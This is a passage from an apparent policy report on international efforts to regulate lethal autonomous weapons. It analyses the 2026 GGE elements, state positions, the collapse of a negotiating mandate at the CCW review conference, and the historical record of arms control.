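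The Pentagon has since shown how fast it can move. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the start of October 2026, and exactly two months later officials issued a memo with near-term deadlines for setting it up, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Between the proposal and the memo, the CCW's review conference gave its experts two more years to work on a draft.

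Soft law can also turn into binding law. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on how states should share information about radioactive releases that cross borders. The Chernobyl accident followed in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They could act that quickly partly because they had already worked out much of the substance, but it took a disaster to persuade them. The change is not automatic. The UN's 2001 programme against the illicit trade in small arms is still only a political commitment a quarter of a century later.

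The experts' draft in Geneva repeats what the guiding principles say about human responsibility, so a sentence that states first accepted as soft law could likewise end up in a treaty. Hiebert, who doubts that the military powers will accept limits soon, wants the countries that signed at A Coruña to write a code of conduct anyway and keep it ready for when those powers see its value. The signatories will have another chance to work on one in April 2027, when Kenya hosts the fourth summit.

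## What the proposed treaty would prohibit and require

The closest text to a draft treaty is a list of "elements" that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted by consensus in September 2026. On 3 September, the French delegate reminded colleagues that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and that the elements could form part of an instrument later (United Nations, 2026). If governments negotiate a treaty, they will probably start from this list, but they could still change any part of it.

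The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the first version in 2024 and kept revising it, which is why diplomats call it the rolling text. According to a later United Nations transcript, he counted 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In the final year, delegates negotiated from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. They finished early on 5 September, but the official date was still 4 September because they had stopped the clock.

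### Which weapons count

The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) recounts that states argued at length over two of these words, one of which was "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on it because it is in the group's title and mandate. Most other states feared that it would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy equipment. The compromise keeps the word but also covers weapons that soldiers can use without killing anyone.

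The other disputed word was "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to require all three abilities, because a description without identification might include ordinary guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand and others replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it, and that the extra word could exclude some weapons. For example, a manufacturer might argue that a munition homing on any strong radar signal selects a target without identifying it. The chair put "identify" back into the December draft.

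Hours before the report was adopted, in den Bosch read out how the group understood the final description, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on its main function or intended purpose. On this reading, a weapon with an autonomous mode seems to fit even when its crew steers it by hand.

He also explained when a person's choice of targets means a weapon is not a LAWS. If the attackers have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, they have made the selection themselves. If they have only named a class, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to attack, it is still a LAWS. This boundary could be hard to apply. An officer who marks a column of 40 vehicles and lets 40 drones divide it among themselves has chosen a formation, but has not chosen which vehicle each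 drone will hit or checked whether one is an ambulance. Drones that can do this could probably also search a whole valley for targets, so that capability might make them LAWS.

Sari (2026) points out that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an operator as a person, so adding a second program to check the first would not make a weapon any less autonomous under the directive.

### The two tiers

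Most treaty supporters favour a two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody could use without violating international humanitarian law (IHL), and the second restricts the rest. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

The December draft's first tier prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It also prohibited targeting civilians and using weapons whose effects soldiers could not anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. These rules mostly restate existing law, so a government that considers its weapons lawful would give up nothing by agreeing to them, and its rivals would get no new reason to hold back. The rule on unpredictable effects might still slow a careless army by requiring it to find out what a weapon does before using it.

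One paragraph went beyond the use of autonomous weapons: states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring those that soldiers could not use lawfully. In den Bosch removed this paragraph on 3 September because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He thought negotiators could return to it in talks on an instrument. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. The final report also omits earlier references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

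The deleted paragraph was the only one that limited what weapons states may own, so this was the most important deletion for anyone who wants a treaty to restrain an arms race. But the limit was weak, because each state would have decided for itself which of its weapons could never be used lawfully. It also set no cap on lawful weapons, so a state could have owned a million drones capable of lawfully hunting tanks without breaking any rule.

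States could also have kept as many of the prohibited weapons as they needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair took this exception from the treaty banning cluster munitions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that one participant objected because he had left out that treaty's requirement to report on the weapons kept. Without reports, a rival could not easily tell whether a state was keeping weapons for training or for use in war.

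### Human judgement and control

The second tier depends on people controlling the weapons that remain legal. Under the December draft, states should:

- keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during the operation
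- be able to switch the weapon off in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects

The draft gave no figures for any of these limits, so a commander could allow a drone three hours or thirty. It also did not limit how many weapons an army may launch. If an army launches 5,000 drones, each limited to one hour, one small area and one strike, it can make up to 5,000 attacks and may well still comply with the draft.

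The limits would do more to prevent accidental battles than to shrink arsenals. Two swarms that must stay inside their own perimeters are less likely to meet, and a swarm that cannot alter its own mission is easier to predict. Being able to switch a swarm off would help less, because a battle between machines could start within a fraction of a second. The September report kept a rule on mission changes, and the chair called "material" a clearer threshold than words such as "substantially".

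Many treaty supporters prefer the term "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand, direct and be able to limit a weapon's use of force. In 2023 Argentina and thirteen other governments submitted a draft protocol that treated such control as necessary for complying with international humanitarian law. Bruun and colleagues interpret this view as requiring a person to make constant, analytical decisions. That interpretation is demanding, since a person can also limit a weapon's use of force by setting its targets and area of operation before launch.

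The December draft used the chair's compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the amount and timing of human involvement to vary. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair asked in a 2025 consultation whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. For the drone that searches a valley for tanks for three hours, the commander's decisions at launch might be enough if there are no civilians in the valley. Over a town, somebody might have to watch throughout and approve each strike. If the treaty required constant control, the drone would need a live link in both places.

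This flexibility made the compromise acceptable to most states, but it also lets each army decide what its own situation requires. The Pentagon has had the same freedom since 2012 because its directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement. States also disagree about whether IHL requires human judgement and control. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think it does so implicitly, while the United States considers them a useful way to comply. India and Israel questioned whether the compromise standard would apply at every stage, from design to use.

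The wording seems to have changed again before adoption. Both in den Bosch and the Turkish delegate spoke in September of "control and human judgement", in which "human" describes only the judgement. This may reflect American objections to the term "human control". Human Rights Watch nevertheless credited the final report with affirming that compliance with the law requires both human control and human judgement. Either version would seem to require control over the weapon as well as judgement.

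### Testing, training and accountability

The December draft also listed what states should do before fielding an autonomous weapon and while it is in service. They should review its legality, review it again after any significant modification, and test the weapon in realistic conditions. They should also train its operators, give them controls they can understand, and reduce both bias in its data and its users' tendency to over-trust it. Because most of these were recommendations, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for changes that would make the testing and review measures mandatory.

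The requirement for legal reviews may have become stronger. The Turkish delegate listed the paragraph on them among those that use "must", where the December draft had "should". Other duties became weaker. In January some participants had asked the chair, Robert in den Bosch, to restore earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability. According to the ICRC, the July draft required all three, as well as explainability. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard such terms as agreed, and he tried to save the paragraph by clarifying it. The adopted report contains none of the four terms.

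The chair also lowered the standard for understanding a weapon. In December, states were to ensure that commanders and operators understood what it could do. By September, they had only to ensure that its use and likely effects "can be understood", because he thought actual understanding was difficult to guarantee. An army could perhaps meet this standard by providing a good manual, even if the operator had not read it.

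The duty to test is the one most relevant to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which teams cut precautions to finish first. If every state tested to the same standard, no state would fall behind by being careful. But each would need to know that its rivals were testing too. The December draft only encouraged a voluntary exchange of review practices, subject to military and commercial secrecy, so a government that suspected its rival of testing less thoroughly would still have a reason to do the same.

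On accountability, the draft repeated the guiding principle that people remain responsible, and required states to investigate incidents that may have broken international humanitarian law. In September the chair shortened one of the closing paragraphs to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. These rules might make a commander more cautious about launching a weapon, but they would not stop a government from buying it.

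### The reservations at adoption

A reservation to a treaty changes the obligations of the state that makes it. The GGE's report creates no obligations, so the reservations delegations voiced in September were statements of how they interpret it. Türkiye made the most detailed one a few hours before adoption.

Türkiye accepted the word "must" only where it reflects obligations that each state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires weapons reviews, so it could endorse a paragraph on reviews without accepting a duty to carry them out. It also denied that the elements reflect settled customary law. Otherwise, lawyers might argue that a text every party had accepted was evidence of rules that bind all states.

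In Türkiye's view, human judgement does not require constant direct control. A weapon may act by itself within limits that a person has authorised, including to navigate and protect itself. If self-protection includes firing back, Türkiye's position would permit the machine reactions that Altmann and Sauer feared could start a battle by accident. Türkiye added that the report does not restrict legitimate research or industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye does not want the work to lead to any binding instrument.

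Others shared some of these concerns. The American delegate wanted the report to separate statements of law from its other content, because states belong to different treaties. Russia said later that month that each state should choose its own forms of control. All these governments joined the consensus, but they did not agree that the elements require anything new of them.

### What the Red Cross wants added

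The ICRC considers the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wants a treaty to go further, above all by banning autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed rule would prohibit developing or using a LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the 1997 mine-ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The rule would prohibit a drone that searches for human shapes or a particular face but allow one that searches for tanks, even though its strikes kill the crew. A drone that searches for rifles would be harder to classify.

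Some of the ICRC's reasons concern use outside armed conflict. Criminals and terrorists might acquire these weapons, and so might police forces, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. The September report would do little about policing because, according to Human Rights Watch, it refers only to IHL, whereas earlier versions referred to international law in general.

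The ICRC also wants to restore a restriction that the July draft had dropped, which limited autonomous weapons to military targets, and to narrow it to objects that are military by nature. A civilian bus, for example, is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and an autonomous weapon might hit it after they have left.

The ban on targeting people would restrain even an army convinced that it could develop and use such weapons lawfully. But states could still race to build machines that fight other machines, such as swarms, missile defences and uncrewed submarines. Those are the weapons the United States and China would be most likely to use against each other at sea. The ban would therefore do more to protect civilians and foot soldiers than to calm a crisis between the two countries.

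### Four systems under the text

The table applies the chair's reading of 4 September to four kinds of system, and then adds the two rules that the ICRC wants.

| System | Under the September elements | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic missile defence | LAWS, allowed within limits | Still allowed |
| A loitering munition that hunts radars | LAWS, allowed within limits | Allowed against military radars only |
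| A drone that locks on to a target a person chose | Not a LAWS, unless it can also choose targets itself | No change |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Not a LAWS | No change |

The ship's gun already meets most of the proposed limits, because it fires at missiles in a small area while a sailor stands ready to stop it. The December draft also left open the possibility of excluding some types of system later, and defences of this kind would be obvious candidates. A treaty based on these elements would therefore affect very few of the weapons navies have used for decades.

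Users of the radar-hunting munition specify the kind of signal it searches for, and the munition then selects which radar to attack. The treaty would require users to limit where and how long it searches, and to make sure it does not misidentify a nearby airport's radar as military.

If the manufacturer gives a guided drone a mode for finding new targets by itself, the drone becomes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), apparently even on flights when the pilot never uses that mode. An army could convert thousands of drones overnight with a software update that would be hard for outsiders to detect.

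The rules on autonomous weapons do not cover recommendation software, because an officer intervenes before the attack, even if only briefly. An army could avoid these rules by keeping an officer in place to approve whatever the software suggested.

### The parts of the race outside the draft

The draft's narrow scope weakens the argument that a treaty would contain an AI arms race. The draft would not restrict the Maven system, the Pentagon's spending on computing infrastructure, Chinese purchases of software for commanders, or research on more capable models.

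AI in nuclear command would also fall outside them. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American strategy for connecting the armed forces' command systems, in which AI helps to organise and analyse incoming information. One of its five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A program that warns a president of an incoming missile is not a LAWS, however much the president relies on it, because it does not engage a target. The December draft did not mention cyber operations either. A program that chose and attacked computer networks by itself would be covered only if states agreed to treat it as a weapon.

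There are good reasons for a narrow text, since the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deals with weapons and consensus would be even harder to reach on a treaty that also regulated intelligence software and data centres. But SIPRI warned in 2025 that states may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI more broadly. A treaty based on the elements could be a first step towards limiting competition in AI, but it would not restrict most of that competition.

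### Proposals that reach further

The UN General Assembly has taken up military AI more broadly, beyond autonomous weapons. In 2025 António Guterres published the first Secretary-General's report on AI in the military domain, and the assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. In May 2025 it also held two days of consultations on autonomous weapons with 96 states. Delegates could discuss police use and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, which receive less attention in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues point out that the assembly includes all UN members and does not need consensus. But its resolutions on these subjects do not bind states, and many of the 2025 talks on AI and security still dealt with terminology and concerns rather than remedies.

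Most proposals on nuclear command would have states promise that a person will always make the decision to launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this principle when they met in November 2024. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. A binding rule could be very short, and it would address the worst possible accident. It would probably not slow competition much, because most nuclear-armed states already say that humans will stay in control. It would also leave advice from AI systems unregulated. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a machine's warning formally makes the decision, but may have little chance to question the warning.

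Fujimoto and Benz want arms control to cover the development and deployment of any military AI that seriously threatens public safety, nuclear deterrence or the balance of power. This scope fits the feared arms race much better than the GGE's elements do, but it is more a research agenda than a draft agreement. They think arms control is unprepared for the task and that it may be too early for formal limits. One of their examples is a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) under which rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. That threat might deter such a bid, but it is not an agreement, and a state that expected sabotage could hide its work.

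They also discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation between governments instead of agreed limits. These measures include the openness about testing that Scharre suggested, and they can apply to decision support and nuclear command as easily as to drones. But they would do little to restrain a government that wants an advantage whatever its rivals do.

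## Which states support a treaty and what they decided in 2026

The experts' list of elements can become a treaty only if the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agree to negotiate one. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, most parties were ready to negotiate, but Russia and the United States were not. Because the parties decide by consensus in practice, either country could block negotiations.

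### Counting the supporters

Estimates of support range from about 70 states to 163 because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's figure of 130 countries that support a binding instrument in principle, compared with about a dozen that oppose one.

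Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a third figure under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the same 98 more loosely, as states supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they exceed the 86 needed for a two-thirds majority and could have opened negotiations under the voting rule that Elvira Rosert proposed in 2021.

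### The states that want a protocol

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a binding protocol to the CCW and wanted to finish a draft within a year. They thought negotiators should settle the open questions during the talks instead of holding another round of discussion. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Belgium was worried about the CCW itself. Earlier in the year, its delegate had complained that the experts' "bubble" needed to produce something with an effect on the real world, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

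Many other states agreed with the aim but not necessarily the deadline. In a working paper published by UNODA (2025), 42 states declared themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding instrument.

Pakistan stands out among supporters because it has nuclear weapons and a much stronger rival, India. It called for a ban as early as 2013, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists its proposal for a legal instrument. India can spend far more on military AI, so Pakistan has good reason to want limits on both countries.

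### Britain, France and Germany

Britain, France and Germany were willing to negotiate but left the legal form open. In 2017 France and Germany had proposed only a political declaration, but by 2022 they and five other European states favoured the two-tier approach.

Britain's position was at first closer to that of the United States. In 2024 it joined the United States and eight other countries in submitting draft articles based on existing law. Four of the eight, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, have since moved to leave the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. Leaving the legal form open probably suits governments that want clearer rules but do not want to break with the United States or bind themselves while Russia is not bound.

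These governments have some public support. In a survey by the polling company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, and support was similarly strong in France and Germany. But the institute campaigns for such a treaty, and people who support "control" may disagree about whether to give up a weapon that an enemy keeps.

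### The United States, Russia, India and Israel

In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States repeated that existing law applies. It argued that governments can adopt a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and can revise it as the technology changes. It said such a text would also avoid creating one set of rules for the countries that ratify a treaty and another for everyone else. The United States added that nobody had established a need for new prohibitions.

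The argument about speed fits poorly with the timetable in the same paper, which allowed until the end of 2029 for a first draft. The seven states wanted a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and the one on blinding lasers took almost three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in 2027 could be in force in 2030, soon after the Americans expected to have their first draft.

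A senior diplomat told Reuters reporter Le Poidevin in September that the American position had hardened during 2026. The United States had also formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the experts' text. Le Poidevin listed Russia, India and Turkey among the states that shared the American preference for guidelines.

Russia objects to new rules and has objected to the procedure for discussing them. India has called a binding instrument premature and wants the subject to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. Israel considers existing law sufficient and, like the United States, stresses that autonomy can make attacks more precise.

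### China

Since 2018 China has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might cover nothing. In a paper for the experts that year, it said such a weapon is lethal, acts without any human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop. Under this definition, China could join a ban and still field a drone that picks its own targets, as long as an operator could switch it off.

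China has not given a strategic reason for supporting a ban while defining narrowly what it would cover. The position lets it side with the majority in principle without promising much.

### Whether positions follow from the race

Much of the evidence is consistent with governments choosing their positions by their place in the race, with the leaders opposing a treaty and the rest supporting it. The United States, Russia and Israel have used AI or drones extensively in recent wars, and Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones. The seven states have less to lose from a treaty, since Panama has no army and those of Ireland and New Zealand are small.

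Other countries fit this pattern less well. China is the main American rival in AI but has not openly opposed a treaty. Britain and France have advanced armed forces but are willing to negotiate. Belarus and North Korea are not leaders in military AI, so their votes against UN resolutions on the subject probably have more to do with their ties to Russia.

The American voting record is the best evidence that domestic politics also matters. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against the one in 2025. It was a leading military power in AI in both years, but its government had changed.

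Rivalry can lead a government to doubt a treaty even if it does not want the weapons, as in Japan's case. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but it asked for "effective rules" instead of binding ones. The Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) defends this view. If Japan's neighbours China, Russia and North Korea stay out of a protocol, it will bind Japan but not them.

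### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table gives the votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The full assembly then votes, usually with a similar result.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
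| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

Austria and 43 co-sponsors put forward the 2023 resolution, according to the ICRC. India, Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against it, and China abstained. In the vote of 29 October 2026, the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and China abstained again.

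The number of supporting states has hardly changed, but their requests have become more demanding. In 2023 governments could vote for a report without committing themselves to anything. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in 2026 the resolution's supporters asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". They left out the words "legally binding", so the 163 votes show support for negotiations but not necessarily for a treaty. The 2025 draft, published by the United Nations, likewise only noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument.

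The UN General Assembly cannot give orders to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a separate treaty that about a third of UN members have not joined. A lopsided assembly vote can embarrass opponents and show supporters how many they are. The assembly can also convene its own negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. In 2026, however, it asked the CCW's parties to negotiate, which returned the question to a body where a single objection can block a decision.

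### The proposals before the conference

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee responsible, released a draft mandate for the conference to adopt. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028, a year later than the seven states had proposed. The United States proposed five more years of expert work, ending with a report to the next review conference in 2031.

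On 12 and 13 November, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings unless the other states restricted observers (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). It wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and without "politicised" remarks, and it wanted the whole observer session to stop if any state complained of a breach. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

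Ireland, speaking as president of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Britain, Panama and the United States also objected, which put the United States and Russia on opposite sides of the dispute. Both meetings ended without an agenda. Delegates had also spent the previous year's annual meeting on procedure. They skipped the general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

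### From "protocol" to "instrument"

Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on Monday 16 November, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working. They still discussed the mandate. On Tuesday Pakistan's delegate said the decision would make or break the convention's credibility. A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline.

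The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold publishes under the name of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. By Thursday evening they had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that someone disputes. The text then changed as follows:

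1. On Friday afternoon, the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed sure what this meant.
2. During the night it became an ordinary "protocol".
3. Supporters then accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol.
4. The presumption disappeared.
5. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
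6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing a Guardian report, the conference ended just before 5:00. Its official closing date remained Friday 20 November.

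Reports differ on who was most to blame. Bot Mutiny emphasises Russia, while the Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate. The final document does not name the states that objected. According to Løvold, Russia made the last objections, but the United States had already helped to weaken the text. Even if Russia had given way at 3:30, the legal force of the instrument to be negotiated would still have been undecided.

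### What the mandate requires

In the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the parties told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞, they did so without prejudging its nature. The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how to implement them. The experts must also consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed further, and recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a "binding protocol".

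| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 30 over two years |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 50 over five years |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument, form undecided | 2028 | 20 over two years |

The experts will have fewer days than any of the proposals would have given them. They will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and for ten days in 2028. Their work under the previous mandate does not suggest they will finish early. According to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch speech on the GGE's work, the parties had asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group took until September 2026 to agree on a list of elements.

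Løvold wrote that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is mostly right about Russia, but the United States had asked for an explicitly non-binding text and more than twice as long to write it, and got neither. A protocol remains possible. The experts' task is also more ambitious, because they now have to write an instrument and not only list what one might contain.

The word "elaborate" has received more attention than it deserves. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the assembly adopted a binding treaty. Unlike that committee, the GGE does not know whether it is writing a treaty, so a delegation can resist firm language on the ground that the text might become law.

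The consensus practice also applies to the 2028 recommendation, so Russia or the United States can stop the experts from recommending a protocol, and Austria or Mexico can stop them from recommending a voluntary text. If no state gives way, the group may make no recommendation, and the parties will face the same choice as in 2026.

### Reactions

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called the mandate a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see it positively or negatively. António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

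The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It was somewhat encouraged that an overwhelming majority had spoken in favor of negotiations, which it thought sent a strong signal.

Campaigners criticized the result more harshly. ABC News quoted Stop Killer Robots as calling it a "watered-down mandate" and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, as describing it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify an outcome, calling such a mandate a "meaningless waste of resources". The pro-treaty states accepted such a mandate anyway, presumably because the alternative was no mandate.

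The Swiss assessment fairly describes what Thöni could achieve under the rules he had. It is less convincing as a measure of progress towards limits on weapons, because states removed the only mention of prohibitions and restrictions during the final hours.

### Negotiating outside the CCW

States that want a treaty do not have to wait for 2028, because they can negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines. In October 1996, after CCW talks had failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban in Ottawa by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. At the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and stayed out of the treaty when the other states refused. In December, 122 states signed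 the treaty.

Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, and 107 states adopted that treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, proposed this route two days before the review conference opened. She said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted any legal restrictions in the CCW, and asked Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process". Løvold drew the same conclusion from the conference's outcome. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute wanted states to use every mechanism "both within and beyond" the CCW.

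Others preferred to keep the talks in the CCW. The seven states had asked for a protocol to it, and in 2025 the 42 states spoke of negotiations "within the CCW". The Associated Press reported that in August Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had said the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules. The convention's parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which would probably not join a treaty negotiated outside it.

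Keeping the major powers in the negotiations does not guarantee that they will be bound, since each party to the convention chooses which protocols to accept. In May 2026 the protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties, 17 fewer than the convention, even though it is widely admired and armies give up almost nothing by accepting it. The worst result for treaty supporters would be a weak protocol that the powers helped to write and then declined to ratify, because the supporters would have given up stronger rules for nothing.

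Advocates of an outside treaty can also hope that the powers will join later. China and France joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1992. But that treaty let them keep their arsenals, while states that joined a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have to give up any such weapons they had.

The choice of forum therefore depends partly on the treaty's purpose. If the main aim is to establish that machines must not seek out and attack people, a hundred willing states can write a clear rule and put pressure on the rest. Mutual restraint between the United States, China and Russia would require all three to take part, and at present only a weak text seems likely to keep them all in the negotiations.

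Supporters could pursue both aims at once, since the new mandate does not prevent talks elsewhere. This may be difficult for small foreign ministries, where the same few diplomats often handle every disarmament treaty. Opponents could also cite a rival process as a reason to do less in Geneva.

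## Whether a treaty could restrain the race

A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain the competition only if armies obeyed it and each believed that its rivals did too. States have tried to limit weapons for more than two thousand years, and the results give some idea of when such limits work.

### The record of arms control

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Its summary has 44 entries. Scharre and Lamberth counted an attempt as a success if states held back in developing, producing, deploying or using the weapon, even if there were some violations. If states signed a treaty and then ignored it, they counted it as a failure.

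| Result | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or largely successful | 26 | Chemical weapons, blinding lasers |
| Mixed or some success | 3 | Incendiary weapons |
| Short-lived | 3 | Size of navies between the world wars |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarines |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows |

The encouraging count of 26 out of 44 covers only the weapons that somebody tried to limit. Scharre and Lamberth stress that states usually compete without any arms control. In nine of the entries, one motive was to limit or prevent an arms race, and seven of those succeeded. However, the seven include weapons in Antarctica and on the moon, which no army badly wanted. Limits on existing arsenals have a weaker record. The naval treaties were short-lived, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe collapsed.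 American and Soviet limits on nuclear weapons survived much longer, but Fujimoto and Benz note that the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the results by how much states want a limit and how feasible it is. A limit appeals more to states if the weapon seems horrible or destabilising and less if it is useful, and usefulness matters most. Most armies gave up poison gas, for example, but the nuclear powers kept nuclear weapons, which are worse. A limit is more feasible if the rule is simple, soldiers can follow it in battle, rivals can see whether others comply, and only a few countries have to agree.

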